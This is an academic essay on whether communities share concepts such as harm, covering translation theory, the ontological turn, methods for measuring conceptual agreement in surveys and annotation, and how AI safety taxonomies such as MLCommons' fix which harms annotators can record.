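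Davidson thinks no evidence could force a translator to decide whether a speaker has different concepts or different beliefs. Suppose a jurist applies his word for siblings to children nursed by the same woman. A translator can translate the word as "siblings" and credit him with the surprising belief that nursing makes children siblings. Or she can translate it as "siblings by birth or milk" and credit him with ordinary beliefs about who nursed whom. If Davidson is right, the boundary between disagreements over categories and disagreements over facts is less sharp than it seemed.

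It doesn't disappear, because we can ask what would settle the dispute without deciding what is part of anyone's concept. Whichever translation we use, evidence about who drank whose milk would not settle whether the couple may marry.

The argument does rule out wholesale incommensurability. Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend called successive scientific theories incommensurable because scientists have no neutral vocabulary for comparing them. Davidson takes the word to mean that nobody can translate one theory into the other, and he argues that we could never have grounds for saying this of another community's entire way of thinking. But he also rejects the opposite conclusion, that all human beings share one scheme, because that claim makes sense only if it also makes sense to say that schemes differ.

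Communities can still differ locally, including in ways that people can explain at length but not translate word for word. The principle of charity requires agreement about most things, but most beliefs concern ordinary matters, such as whether the canoe leaks, whether it rained yesterday, or whether one man is taller than another. Two communities could agree about thousands of such matters and still disagree about who may marry whom.

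### Understanding without translating

Davidson treats the ability to translate people's words as the test of whether we can understand them. Alasdair MacIntyre rejected this in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988). An anthropologist or a migrant can learn a language as a child does, by living among its speakers rather than matching its words to ones she already knows. MacIntyre called this learning a second first language. Someone with two first languages understands both, so she can tell when a sentence in one has no equivalent in the other.

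One of his examples is a city in the north of Ireland. The Irish name "Doire Columcille" identified it as Saint Columba's oak grove, while "Londonderry" identified it as a settlement founded from London. Both names refer to the same place, but in the communities that used them, each also expressed a view of how the place began and whose it was. A translator who replaced one name with the other would lose that view or reverse it.

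Moral words can work the same way. An outsider could memorise the list of men whom a Cashinahua speaker calls *txai* without knowing what a man owes his *txai*, or when withholding the word would be an insult. She might learn this only by living among the Cashinahua, and might then be able to use the word well but not translate it.

A defender of Davidson could reply that English speakers can borrow *txai*, learn how to use it, and then translate the sentences that contain it. But then interpretation can succeed by adding a concept to the interpreter's stock, without finding an equivalent already there. Adding *txai* lets English express something it could not express before, at least not in a single word.

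European traders added a concept in this way. Graeber (2015), in *Radical alterity is just another way of saying "reality"*, cites William Pietz's work on merchants in West Africa in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. The merchants met people who said that certain objects were gods but made them and threw them away as needed. They had no word for this, so they invented "fetish". European thinkers later used the idea to look at their own commerce and sexual habits in a new way. When scholars took the resulting theories back to the African evidence, they found that the merchants' original idea of a fetish was badly wrong and didn't match the concept that the Africans had.

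MacIntyre's point limits what we can conclude from a failure to translate. If a Brahman's account of pollution has no English equivalent, that is not evidence that he is confused, and the English speaker may have something to learn from him. But the point does not show that translation could fail completely, because a learner has to start with things both communities talk about, such as rain and canoes.

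### The ontological turn

Some anthropologists think it is a mistake to search for common ground. Viveiros de Castro is a leading figure in the ontological turn, a movement that suggests worlds may vary as well as worldviews. He finds in many indigenous societies of the Americas a set of ideas he calls perspectivism. According to these ideas, jaguars see themselves as people and see manioc beer where humans see blood. Tapirs see their ceremonial house where humans see a muddy salt lick.

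According to Viveiros de Castro, perspectivism holds that jaguars and humans have the same kind of soul, and so the same concepts. Those concepts apply to different things because jaguars and humans have different bodies. On his reading, it would be a mistake to say that they see the same liquid differently, because that assumes one nature and many cultures, as modern Westerners do. Perspectivism instead assumes one culture and many natures.

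He bases a theory of translation on this. An equivocation, in his sense, occurs when people use the same word for different things because they start from different premises. It is not an error, since neither side has broken its own rules. The equivocation is uncontrolled when they don't notice it. A translator controls it by remembering the difference and letting the foreign concept change her own concepts, instead of assuming that both sides must ultimately mean the same thing.

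His example is Nascimento's album *Txai*. A friend asked him to write a sleeve note explaining that *txai* meant "brother" and expressed solidarity. He replied that it could mean almost anything except "brother". Brothers are related through the parents they share. Brothers-in-law are related through a woman who is one man's sister and the other man's wife, so each is connected to her differently. A Brazilian who calls a stranger "brother" and a Cashinahua man who calls him *txai* are both being friendly, but the Brazilian appeals to a likeness and the Cashinahua man to a difference.

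This is a good account of the word, and Davidson could accept all of it. Readers can see how *txai* differs from "brother" because they already know what sisters, wives and strangers are. Viveiros de Castro tells translators to presume difference, but he explains the difference using things that both sides recognise.

### The hunting programme in Paraguay

Blaser (2009), in *The Threat of the Yrmo*, applies the idea of uncontrolled equivocation to a political conflict. In 1999, after a four-year ban on commercial hunting, the Yshiro people of northern Paraguay wanted permits to hunt capybara, caiman and anaconda. Prodechaco, a development project funded by the European Union, agreed to help if the hunting was sustainable. One of its directors explained that this meant keeping the number of animals constant over the years. The Yshiro leaders accepted this, and everyone seemed to agree about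 what the programme involved. Two months after it began, Prodechaco and government inspectors accused Yshiro and other hunters of "devastation", saying they were ignoring the rules and entering private land and Brazilian territory.

Both sides had wanted to keep the animals from declining, but they had different ideas about what causes a decline. Many Yshiro, especially those who call themselves traditionalists, hold that each animal is an emanation of an original being of its kind, a *bahlut*. The *bahlut* gives people animals through shamans, and people must return the gift by performing rituals and sharing widely. If the animals become scarce, someone has usually failed to share. At community meetings about the programme, people therefore asked how widows and single mothers would benefit. The officials saw this as a matter of welfare, while the traditionalists saw it as part of keeping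 up the supply of animals.

Blaser argues that "animals" were different entities for each side, not the same animals seen from different perspectives, and that each side was maintaining a different world through its practices. He calls the study of such conflicts political ontology. In his view, calling them conflicts between cultural perspectives assumes the officials' view that there is one nature and various beliefs about it.

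He is right that this was more than an ordinary disagreement about facts. Suppose the hunters shared everything and the capybara population still declined. A biologist would blame the hunting. A traditionalist could reply that reciprocity must have failed elsewhere in the network, and the two might never agree on a test. But this supports only the claim that they had different categories. The hunters and the inspectors could point to the same dead capybara, and Blaser can explain the *bahlut* in English, just as Whorf could explain Hopi.

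Some of the conflict did not involve categories. A Yshiro friend told Blaser that limits on fishing made no sense because fish come with the birds of rain. He also complained that the government let well-fed tourists take all the fish they wanted while it stopped the Yshiro from feeding their families. An official who had never heard of the birds of rain could understand this second complaint.

### Graeber's objection

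The anthropologist David Graeber wrote that Ravololona, a charm in Madagascar, cannot really stop hail from falling on crops. Viveiros de Castro criticised him for overruling the local conception of magical power without questioning his own assumptions. Graeber answered that people in the area said this kind of thing all the time. In Betafo, where he did his fieldwork, many insisted that Ravololona was a fraud. Most added that other hail charms probably did work, and a few denied that any did. They argued about it for entertainment. An anthropologist who treated the charm's power as real within the local world would be siding with some of them against others.

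Graeber's larger objection is that the ontological turn puts claims beyond criticism. If a community's concepts determine what is real for it, no outsider can tell its members that they are mistaken. Martin Holbraad, who studied diviners in Cuba, had written that the approach protects Western science and common sense as well as the people anthropologists study. Graeber thinks this is a serious fault because, under this approach, a Cuban diviner who says that powder is power may speak with authority about Cuban divination but has nothing to tell a physicist about powder or anyone else about power.

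Somebody must also decide where each world ends. Graeber found that ideas about medicine were much the same throughout Madagascar, while ideas about ancestors varied by region. He asks whether two Malagasy people could then share a reality when they treat an illness but not when they honour the dead, and why they might not share one with Londoners in matters of epidemiology. Whoever draws the boundary must also choose whose statements represent the people inside it, and usually chooses those of people with authority.

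Holbraad and Pedersen's *The Ontological Turn* (2017) gives the usual reply, that the turn is only a method. Their example is Marcel Mauss's account of Maori gifts, in which people return a gift because it contains something of the giver's spirit. Holbraad and Pedersen would have anthropologists ask what "person" and "thing" would have to mean for the practice to make sense, and let the answer change how they think, rather than say that the Maori fail to distinguish people from things. They add that the method applies to any society, and they have used it on subjects such as security and revolution, so it can also question Western assumptions.

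This reply answers part of the objection. A method contains no claim about hail, so it cannot protect such a claim from criticism, and we can judge it by whether it helps anthropologists notice things they would otherwise miss. It would have been useful, for example, to ask what an animal is for the Yshiro before signing an agreement about animals. But a method cannot establish Blaser's claim that the Yshiro and the inspectors live in different worlds. The reply also does not cover what anthropologists should do about the sceptics in Betafo.

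Graeber thinks that there is one reality, which nobody will ever fully understand, and that people need many theories of it, some of which can't be compared by a common standard. He thinks this view takes the Malagasy more seriously because it allows that defenders of the charm Ravololona might be right. He doubts that the charm can stop hail, but if it can, he is wrong about the same reality that its defenders live in.

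### How strong a thesis pluralism needs

People who say that communities have different ontologies may mean any of three things, and the arguments above bear on them differently.

The weakest thesis is that people describe the same world with different vocabularies. They sort the same babies, rivers and animals into different categories, which others can learn. A category may suit one purpose and not another, and people who use it may believe false things. Davidson's argument does not affect this thesis, which the dispute over milk siblings illustrates.

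A stronger thesis is that there are many equally good descriptions, and that nothing in the world makes one of them the right one. Hilary Putnam defended a version of this thesis, called internal realism. Since Davidson had attacked the idea that schemes organise neutral material, philosophers have asked whether Putnam's view depends on that idea. *Is internal realism a philosophy of scheme and content* argues that it does, and that this makes the view largely unsatisfactory. The thesis may be easier to defend in small cases. The human who counts two objects on the table and the Martian who counts three can translate each other's reports, so neither has an untranslatable scheme. But philosophers still dispute whether their counts are equally good, and it would take a further argument to show that two moral categories are equally good. The hospital's category of sibling is better for predicting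 inherited disease, but that doesn't make it better for deciding who may marry.

The strongest thesis is that there are many worlds. Blaser defends it and Viveiros de Castro often writes as if it were true, but Holbraad and Pedersen decline to assert it.

Category pluralism, the practice of taking more than one set of categories into account in a decision, requires only that the weakest of the three theses be true. A milk bank that records its donors can take the jurists' category into account without deciding that it is as good as the hospital's, or that the babies live in two worlds. The bank needs to know that the category exists, how the families apply it, and what they will do as a result. None of the three theses settles whether the bank *ought* to take the category into account, because even if two descriptions were equally good, a hospital might have room for only one on its forms.

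The stronger theses can also cause problems. If nothing could show a community's category to be mistaken, dissenters within that community would have no case to make. If the Yshiro and the inspectors were really dealing with different animals, it would be hard to say what they were supposed to be sharing or protecting together.

Blaser worries that officials who assume there is a single world will also assume that they already have the correct description of it. Paraguay's government did treat the Yshiro hunters as unreasonable and respond with coercion when the hunting programme broke down. But someone can believe in a single world without believing that the government has described it fully. The officials could have asked the Yshiro what they meant by an animal, and what they thought would make the animals disappear, before either side agreed to anything.

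## How to measure whether people share a concept

It is hard to find out whether two communities share a concept such as harm, because people's answers can differ for reasons unrelated to their concepts. One person may misread a question or press the wrong key. Another may see the same features as everyone else but give one of them more weight. Researchers have good methods for ruling out carelessness but have much more trouble ruling out differences in weight.

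### Asking the same question twice

The simplest check for noise is to repeat the question. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, did this in an experiment with 1,799 people in the United States. Half judged animals and half judged politicians. Each participant received one target word, such as "finch", and 36 pairs of other animals or politicians. They said which member of each pair was more similar to the target, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Every pair came up twice.

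Participants gave the same answer both times in 88 per cent of cases, but two different people agreed on average only 50 per cent of the time. If everyone had the same concept of a finch and departed from it only by accident, these two figures should be about equal. Random guessing would also produce 50 per cent agreement between people, but participants would then have matched their own earlier answers only half the time, so the 88 per cent rules out guessing.

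The figures have some weaknesses. Participants gave both answers in one sitting, so some may have remembered their first answer. Marti and colleagues also report that agreement between people ranged from 33 to 62 per cent across the words. With only two options, average agreement over all pairs of people can't fall much below 50 per cent, so they must have calculated it some other way, and the two percentages may not be strictly comparable.

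Next, they estimated how many concepts lay behind the answers. They recorded each person's 36 answers as a string of zeros and ones, and used a computer model to sort people with similar strings into groups. The model, called a Chinese restaurant process, balances having few groups, which is simpler, against having many, which fits individual answers better but explains less. It treats people as diners who arrive one by one and tend to join the tables with the most people, but may start a new one. This favours a small number of groups. The model also tends to seat people who answer alike at the same table. The researchers set the expected noise so that two members of a group would match 88 per cent of the time, the same rate at which individuals matched themselves. The model therefore tends to add a group only when people differ by more than their own inconsistency would explain.

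With up to 100 people per word, the model found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. Two people picked at random had a 14 to 70 per cent chance of belonging to the same group for an animal, and a 13 to 33 per cent chance for a politician.

A larger sample would probably contain more groups. To estimate how many, Marti and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to count species. If a biologist catches many species only once, there are probably others that she has not caught at all. In its basic form, the estimate is

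total = S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

where S is the number of groups found, n is the number of people, and f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of groups with exactly one and exactly two members. If 100 people form 10 groups, of which 4 have one member and 2 have two, the estimate is 10 + 0.99 × 16/4, or about 14. Using an extended version of this formula, the researchers concluded that even a common noun has at least ten to thirty variants in the population.

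Participants were largely unaware of this variation. On every trial, they also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. For most questions the average guess was about two-thirds, whatever the true figure, and people typically thought they were in the majority even when almost nobody agreed with them. They did guess higher when agreement was very high, so they were not ignoring the question. If people make the same mistake about moral words, they will often assume an opponent uses a word the way they do and conclude that the opponent doesn't care.

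### Whether the groups differ in concepts or weights

The similarity task rules out much of the noise, but people's answers can still differ because they give different weight to the same features. Suppose two people agree that a penguin has feathers, lays eggs and swims. One says it is more like a chicken than a whale because it has feathers, and the other says it is more like a whale because it swims. The model might put these two people in different groups, although they agree on every fact about penguins and would pick out the same birds at a zoo. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that similarity depends on the respects in which people compare things. They reply that different judgments still indicate some underlying difference, which is true, but the difference may be in how much importance people give a shared feature.

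Their second experiment used direct questions about the features. Sixteen people listed adjectives for the animals or the politicians. Another 1,000 people then said yes or no to whether each of 105 of these features applied to each of two animals or two politicians, again answering every question twice. Their two answers matched 86 per cent of the time, and the model found 6 to 11 groups for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians.

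People can say whether a seal is slippery without deciding how much slipperiness matters, so this task reduces the problem of weights. But it creates another problem, because people may understand the adjectives differently. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. The researchers concede that these people may have had different ideas of seals or different ideas of grace. Chalmers's method of elimination has the same problem when the sentence that replaces a disputed word contains another disputed word.

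Neither experiment tested moral terms, and a person with an unusual concept of a finch may have a conventional concept of cruelty, or the reverse. The researchers also didn't compare communities, since their participants were a fairly homogeneous group of people in the United States. But if people within one community have several concepts of a finch, as the results suggest, then finding that an Indian and an American have different concepts of harm would be little evidence of a difference between India and America. Researchers would need to show that people differ more between the communities than within them.

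A newer method could be applied to moral words more easily. *Centroid analysis* (Petrenco and Günther, 2026) collects the words that people associate with a target word and looks up each one in a language model that represents meanings as points in space. The average of those points, the centroid, is the estimate of the person's or group's concept. In an earlier test, people had to convey a word such as "dragon" by offering a different word, such as "beast". The target was the closest word to the centroid of everyone's responses 38.6 per cent of the time, and among the closest five 73.4 per cent. Petrenco and Günther suggest using the method to compare what left-wing and right-wing participants mean by "freedom" or "justice".

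That would be a useful start, but the method assigns each response the same location no matter who gives it. If two communities both associate "harm" with "family", but one means the family's members and the other means its reputation, their centroids will not reflect this difference. Associations also don't show which acts people would call harmful.

### Comparing surveys across countries

Cross-cultural psychologists more often give the same questionnaire to people in several countries and compare their scores. This makes sense only if the questionnaire has the same measurement properties everywhere, which is called measurement invariance. To test for it, they use a model of how people arrive at their answers:

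x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is a person's answer to one item, and η (eta) is the attitude the questionnaire is meant to measure, which nobody can observe directly. The loading, λ (lambda), is how much the answer rises when the attitude rises by one unit. The intercept, τ (tau), is the expected answer of someone whose attitude is at zero, which usually stands for the average. The last term, ε (epsilon), is error.

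Suppose a questionnaire about family loyalty asks people to rate statements such as "Nobody should bring shame on their family" from 1 to 7. Psychologists test such a questionnaire for three levels of invariance, each stricter than the last.

At the configural level, the same items must group together in each country. This would fail if answers about shame correlated with answers about loyalty in one country but with answers about religion in another. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* explains that a failure can mean either that the questionnaire measures different things in the two groups, or that measuring the same thing in both requires different items. In either case, researchers can't compare the scores.

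At the metric level, the loadings must also be equal. If λ is 1 in one country and 0.5 in the other, a one-unit increase in loyalty raises the answer by one point in the first and half a point in the second. Researchers then can't safely compare how strongly loyalty is related to, say, voting between the countries.

At the scalar level, the intercepts must be equal too. Suppose λ is 1 in both countries but τ is 3 in the first and 4.5 in the second. People with a loyalty of 1 will answer 4 in the first country and 5.5 in the second, apart from error. A researcher who compared the averages would conclude that the second country was more loyal, when its people were only more willing to agree with the statement. Fischer and Karl (2019), in *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R*, complain that researchers too often ignore such failures and compare the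 scores anyway.

Results can be unsettled, as they are for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. It is based on a theory that people have at least five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* tested the questionnaire's short version in 30 societies and found support for the five concerns. But the loadings differed between Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies and the others, as one would expect if the questionnaire passed at the configural level but failed at the metric level.

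The short version did worse in another study, which covered 27 countries. According to *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, the model failed in most of them because the five concerns were too highly correlated and too numerous for the data, so people's answers did not separate five concerns. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues revisited the theory and developed a new version of the questionnaire.

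Even a clear failure of invariance does not prove that people have different concepts. *A quantitative survey measure of moral evaluations of patient substance misuse* compared health professionals in California, urban France and urban China, and found only configural invariance. The researchers thought that people in the three places might have interpreted the wording differently or held different moral beliefs. But the survey format could also have contributed, since everyone in California answered online while some people in France and China answered on paper. Professionals in some countries may also have been more inclined to give the answers they thought they should.

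A questionnaire can also pass every test when people don't share the concept. Communities A and B from the diagnosis example both condemn breaches of confidence but disagree about which act is a breach. A questionnaire that asked only whether such breaches are wrong could pass at all three levels without detecting this disagreement. Researchers have to ask about particular acts to find it.

### Agreement between people who label cases

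People who label data for AI systems do apply categories to particular cases. Researchers often summarise how well they agree with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, the proportion of pairs of labels for the same case that differ. Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, the proportion that would differ among pairs drawn at random from the labels for all cases. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that people agree no more than chance would predict.

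Suppose two raters from community A and two from community B decide whether each of four acts is harmful.

| What the doctor does with the diagnosis | Both raters from A | Both raters from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tells the patient's employer | harmful | harmful |
| 2. Tells the family before the patient | harmful | not harmful |
| 3. Tells the patient before the family | not harmful | harmful |
| 4. Tells the patient and family together | not harmful | not harmful |

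Four raters make six pairs. No pair disagrees about act 1 or act 4, while four of the six pairs disagree about each of acts 2 and 3. Averaging over the acts gives Dₒ = (0 + 4/6 + 4/6 + 0)/4 = 1/3. Of the 16 labels, 8 are "harmful" and 8 are "not harmful". After one label is drawn at random, 8 of the remaining 15 differ from it, so Dₑ = 8/15. Alpha is therefore 1 − (1/3)/(8/15) = 0.375.

Within each community, the raters agree on everything, so alpha is 1. A researcher who saw only the overall alpha might blame careless raters or vague instructions. Calculating alpha separately for each community reveals the split, provided the researcher knows which community each rater belongs to or can find the groups by clustering.

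Alpha doesn't show why the raters disagree, because three different explanations could produce the same 16 labels and the same alpha. The raters may have different categories, with A's raters thinking the news belongs to the patient and B's thinking it belongs to the family. They may instead give different weights to the same harms. All four might agree that patients who hear second lose control over their own news and that patients who hear first have to bear it alone, but A's raters might care more about control and B's about loneliness. Or they may disagree about the facts. All four might count only the patient's distress as harm, with A's raters believing that patients suffer most when others hear first and B's believing that they suffer most when they hear alone.

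Researchers could ask further questions to find out whether the two communities disagree about facts, weights or categories. They could ask raters to judge features of the case, such as how distressed the patient would be after each act. If the two communities gave different estimates, they would disagree at least about the facts. Researchers could also ask raters for their reasons. To tell a difference in weights from a difference in categories, they could ask A's raters whether B's objection is a minor consideration or not a consideration at all.

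People often explain their judgments poorly, so asking them to judge new cases may be more informative than asking for their reasons. Suppose the patient hears the news before her family does, with a close friend beside her, and is not distressed. B's raters should stop calling the act harmful if they objected only to loneliness or distress, but not if they objected because the doctor bypassed the family.

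Alpha also depends on which cases the researchers choose. If they drop acts 1 and 4 and keep only the disputed ones, Dₒ becomes 2/3 and Dₑ becomes 4/7. Alpha then falls from 0.375 to about −0.17, even though nobody has changed their concept or their labels. A negative alpha means people disagree more than chance would predict.

### Negative agreement about streets in Montreal

Negative agreement values have also appeared in a real dataset. In *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (Mushkani, 2025), twelve people from seven community organisations described 100 images of Montreal street scenes, half photographs and half synthetic. They filled in 230 forms, each covering 30 dimensions, from seating and vegetation to overall impression. Agreement was highest on seating, economic activity and the number of people present, and lowest or unstable on inclusive design, size and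 "temporal aspects".

Mushkani used the labels to test seven AI models that can interpret images, and found that the models tended to match the human consensus better where people agreed more. In the later paper on AI pluralism, Mushkani reports that alpha was negative on some dimensions, interprets this as systematic disagreement, and warns against treating these dimensions as having stable correct answers.

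The warning is sensible, but the form may have caused much of the disagreement. People had to choose one label under "temporal aspects" from a list that included "daytime", "night", "weekday" and "weekend". One person might choose "daytime" and another "weekend" for the same sunny Saturday, and this would count as a disagreement when alpha is calculated. Mushkani (2026) acknowledges in *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* that options that are not mutually exclusive can lower reliability.

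On dimensions where people could choose several labels, alpha counted only identical sets as agreement. If one person ticked trees and grass and another ticked trees, grass and bushes, this counted as complete disagreement. The Jaccard index instead divides the number of labels the two people share by the number that either of them chose, which here gives 2/3. On the size dimension, people judged from an image whether a space was smaller than 500 square metres, so people with the same concept of size could easily make different guesses. Each image also had only one to three raters, so a slightly negative alpha is weak evidence of anything systematic.

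People can also agree on a label while having different concepts. Two people might both call a public square "accessible", one because it has no steps and the other because it is near a bus stop.

Mushkani suggests revising disputed categories, having people label the images again and checking whether reliability changes. This would help find the cause of the disagreement. If asking separately about the time of day and the day of the week removed the disagreement, the form had caused it. If people agreed on where the steps and bus stops were but still disagreed about accessibility, a difference in categories or weights would be more likely. Treating the majority label as correct would hide both the disagreement and its cause, and could contribute to what Mushkani calls ontological flattening, the conversion of contested meanings into a technical category that people treat as neutral.

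### Rating how harmful a request is

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed of these datasets on harm. The dataset contains 15,000 ratings from 100 people in the United States, who each judged the same 150 prompts, or messages to an AI assistant. They imagined that the assistant gave a helpful and accurate reply, and rated the potential harm from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a request for help with trafficking children marked the top. One of the prompts that divided people most was a question about which objects academic studies mention most often in cases of self-harm.

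The researchers used an AI model to write 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, ranging from benign to clearly harmful, then selected 150 prompts from this pool, favoring borderline ones. The dataset is therefore good for studying disagreement, but it can't show how often people disagree about ordinary requests.

Li and colleagues then tried to explain the ratings. Other AI models had scored each prompt for 16 types of harmful action, 7 types of harmful effect and 39 values. Features of the prompts explained about 27 per cent of the variation in ratings, while the raters' demographic and psychological traits, without interactions, explained about 2 per cent. Some traits also changed a feature's effect. For example, a prompt's score for child harm raised liberals' ratings slightly more than conservatives'.

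The analysis could hardly have shown anything except a difference in weights, here that liberals care slightly more about child harm, because each prompt had the same feature scores for every rater. Suppose one person thinks a question about teenagers' dating involves harm to children and another doesn't. The model has only one child-harm score for that prompt, so it can represent their disagreement only as a difference in how much the score matters to them. Using the same scores for everyone repeats the mistake of the observer who assumed that B described the diagnosis case as A did.

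Some of the disagreement in the ratings may also be noise. Li and colleagues excluded eight people who failed attention checks, and the rest gave harmful test prompts an average rating of 92 and benign ones an average of 7, which shows that they were paying attention. But the researchers do not report asking anyone to rate the same borderline prompt twice, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement is the kind of inconsistency that Marti and colleagues measured.

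After seeing 100 of one person's ratings, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 predicted that person's other 50 with an average error of about 20 points, compared with about 25 points when it saw the group's average ratings instead. A model can improve in this way without learning anything about a person's concept of harm. It may learn only that the person tends to give high ratings, which would be a difference in the intercept, τ.

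Researchers could get closer to the concepts by asking raters who might be harmed by each request and how. They could then repeat the analysis using each rater's own answers in place of the AI models' scores. If liberals and conservatives then gave child harm the same weight, the apparent difference in weights would have come from describing the requests differently. Those descriptions could differ because people have different concepts or because they have different beliefs about what the reply would lead to, so the researchers would still have to ask what people expected to happen.

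## How annotation schemas and safety taxonomies fix one set of categories

The raters in PluriHarms judged how harmful requests were, but the researchers had already used AI models to help choose the requests and the features that might explain the ratings. Organisations that build and test AI systems make similar choices on a larger scale. They write annotation schemas, which contain the labels, definitions and instructions that people follow when labelling data. Many also adopt a safety taxonomy, a fixed list of hazards for training, filtering or testing models. In doing so, organisations can settle a disagreement over categories before anyone labels the data.

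In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied earlier classifications, including the international classification of diseases, a classification of nurses' work and the racial categories of apartheid South Africa. They argued that a classification makes some things easy to see and count while leaving others out, and that people stop noticing it once their forms and databases depend on it. The nurses' case also shows why people want classifications. If cheering up a patient has no code, it doesn't appear in the hospital's records, and nobody budgets for it. Giving it a code makes the work visible but also easier for managers to control.

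### An Aboriginal presenter who did not exist

In December 2025, a cheerful, AI-generated Aboriginal man called Jarren began presenting wildlife videos on an account named Bush Legend. His creator was a South African man living in New Zealand. Guenzler (2026) reports in *Social media accounts featuring AI-generated Indigenous host slammed as 'digital Blackface'* that the account had close to 200,000 followers, many of whom seemed to think Jarren was real, and that it invited them to subscribe for $2.99 a month.

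Terri Janke, a Wuthathi, Yadhaigana and Meriam lawyer, complained that the videos took space from real First Nations voices. Reconciliation SA's *beyond appropriation the cost to real aboriginal creators* makes the same point about Aboriginal people trying to build an audience. Janke also objected to anyone simulating Aboriginal identity without cultural respect and protocol, calling this "another way culture is taken, repackaged and exploited for attention and profit".

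The complaint about space would be much weaker if no Aboriginal presenter had lost viewers. The complaint about identity would remain, because it is about an outsider using something that belongs to a people without their agreement. The Havasupai made a similar objection to research on their migration.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write the script for such a video, and it produces a friendly, accurate talk about wombats in the voice of an invented Aboriginal man. An annotator who agrees with Janke reads the script and judges that it wrongs Aboriginal people. What happens to her judgment depends on other people's decisions, most of them made before she saw the script.

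### Choosing the hazards and the prompts

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, publishes one of the best-known safety taxonomies. According to *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), a small group drafted the first version over ten weeks, with comments from weekly meetings of a larger working group. They interviewed 12 experts from civil society and reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies, as well as datasets, research papers and companies' rules for online communities. They gave priority to hazards that were widely recognised as illegal around the world or that posed especially high risks to society or individuals.

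The first version had 13 categories and tests for seven of them. The tests assumed an adult in Western Europe or North America who was chatting in English. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, present version 1.0, which has 12 categories because advice about elections became part of a broader category:

- physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons
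- non-physical hazards: intellectual property, defamation, non-violent crimes, hate, and privacy
- contextual hazards, which testers can leave out where they don't apply: sexual content, and specialised advice on elections, money, health or law

MLCommons has kept the same number of categories in its AILuminate benchmark while adding languages. It added French in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* describes tests in English, French and Chinese that still use 12 categories, and reports that 109 models have been tested.

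The categories largely determine what annotators see. For version 1.0, MLCommons paid suppliers to write prompts and put 1,000 from each category into each of its two test sets. A harm without a category therefore has no prompts of its own, and the wombat script would come up only if a prompt about something else produced it. Annotators can still disagree about the replies they see, but their disagreement about anything else isn't recorded.

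Even a benchmark designed for one country can exclude contested harms at this stage. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) tests models in Bengali on 17 kinds of harm that matter in Bangladesh, including dowry violence, acid attacks and the adulteration of food with formalin. To be included, a harm had to be explicitly illegal under a Bangladeshi statute or considered harmful from every reasonable local viewpoint. This rule protects the benchmark from accusations of taking sides, but it also leaves hardly any harms that Bangladeshis disagree about, except those a statute already prohibits.

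Participants can likewise join too late to change the list of categories. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes how Tattle, an Indian organisation, worked with social workers, journalists, psychologists and researchers to write Hindi prompts that reflected life in India better than machine translations would. They wrote 1,000 prompts on hate and 1,000 on sex-related crimes. They could influence what counted as a realistic example of hate in Hindi, but they were writing for two categories that already existed.

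### What the labels can record

Suppose the wombat script does reach the annotator. MLCommons' categories cover several wrongs the script might also involve. If it copied a storyteller's published work, it could violate intellectual property rights. If the user had said he planned to trick subscribers into paying a man who did not exist, the script might help him commit fraud, though the victims would be the subscribers. If it mocked Aboriginal people, it would count as hate.

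None of these categories covers Janke's complaint about identity. The definition of hate requires content to "demean or dehumanize" someone, and the script is admiring. Defamation requires a false statement likely to injure a living person's reputation, and privacy concerns sensitive information about an individual. Ghosh and colleagues also allow story characters to say things that the chatbot itself may not. The annotator would therefore have to mark the script as acceptable.

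Her complaint would fit the general definition of harm that MLCommons started from. Vidgen and colleagues borrowed it from an international standard, which defines harm as a negative event or social development "entailing value damage or loss to people". A people's loss of control over its own identity could well qualify. The list of hazards is narrower than this definition. Ghosh and colleagues say they designed the taxonomy to classify hazardous content, not to assess the risk of actual harm, so a missing category does not imply that nobody was hurt.

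Safety taxonomies differ in what they omit. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) checks whether each category definition in 17 safety taxonomies concerns the system's output or the user's state. Llama Guard, Meta's safety filter, has a category for replies that encourage self-harm. OpenAI's moderation system has a similar category and another for people who say they are harming themselves or intend to. An annotator who had only categories for the system's output could not record that a child was in distress if the chatbot's reply was harmless.

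The usual remedy is an "other" box, which lets annotators report harms that the designers did not think of, but someone has to read the answers and act on them. *Pluralis v0.1*, a multicultural benchmark, turns recurring "other" answers into new categories. *Going PLACES* (2026) used the box in a project in which people in the Global South looked for harmful behaviour in image generators. A language model grouped the "other" answers, and two of the researchers then coded the groups. They found harms missing from the form's own options, including one they call "ontological erasure". But they also mapped their codes onto existing taxonomies where they could, which can put a new kind of harm back under an old category.

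An "Other" category hides what it contains when nobody specifies it. The OECD's *AI-Generated Indigenous Avatar Sparks Outcry Over Cultural Appropriation* (2026) is an entry about Jarren, the avatar in the title, in a public database of AI incidents. Its AI-written text, which does not represent the OECD's official view, mentions harm to communities and the lack of community consent. But the field for affected stakeholders contains only the word "Other", and the harm types are reputational, psychological, and human or fundamental rights. A count of incidents by stakeholder would group this one with all the others that didn't fit a named category.

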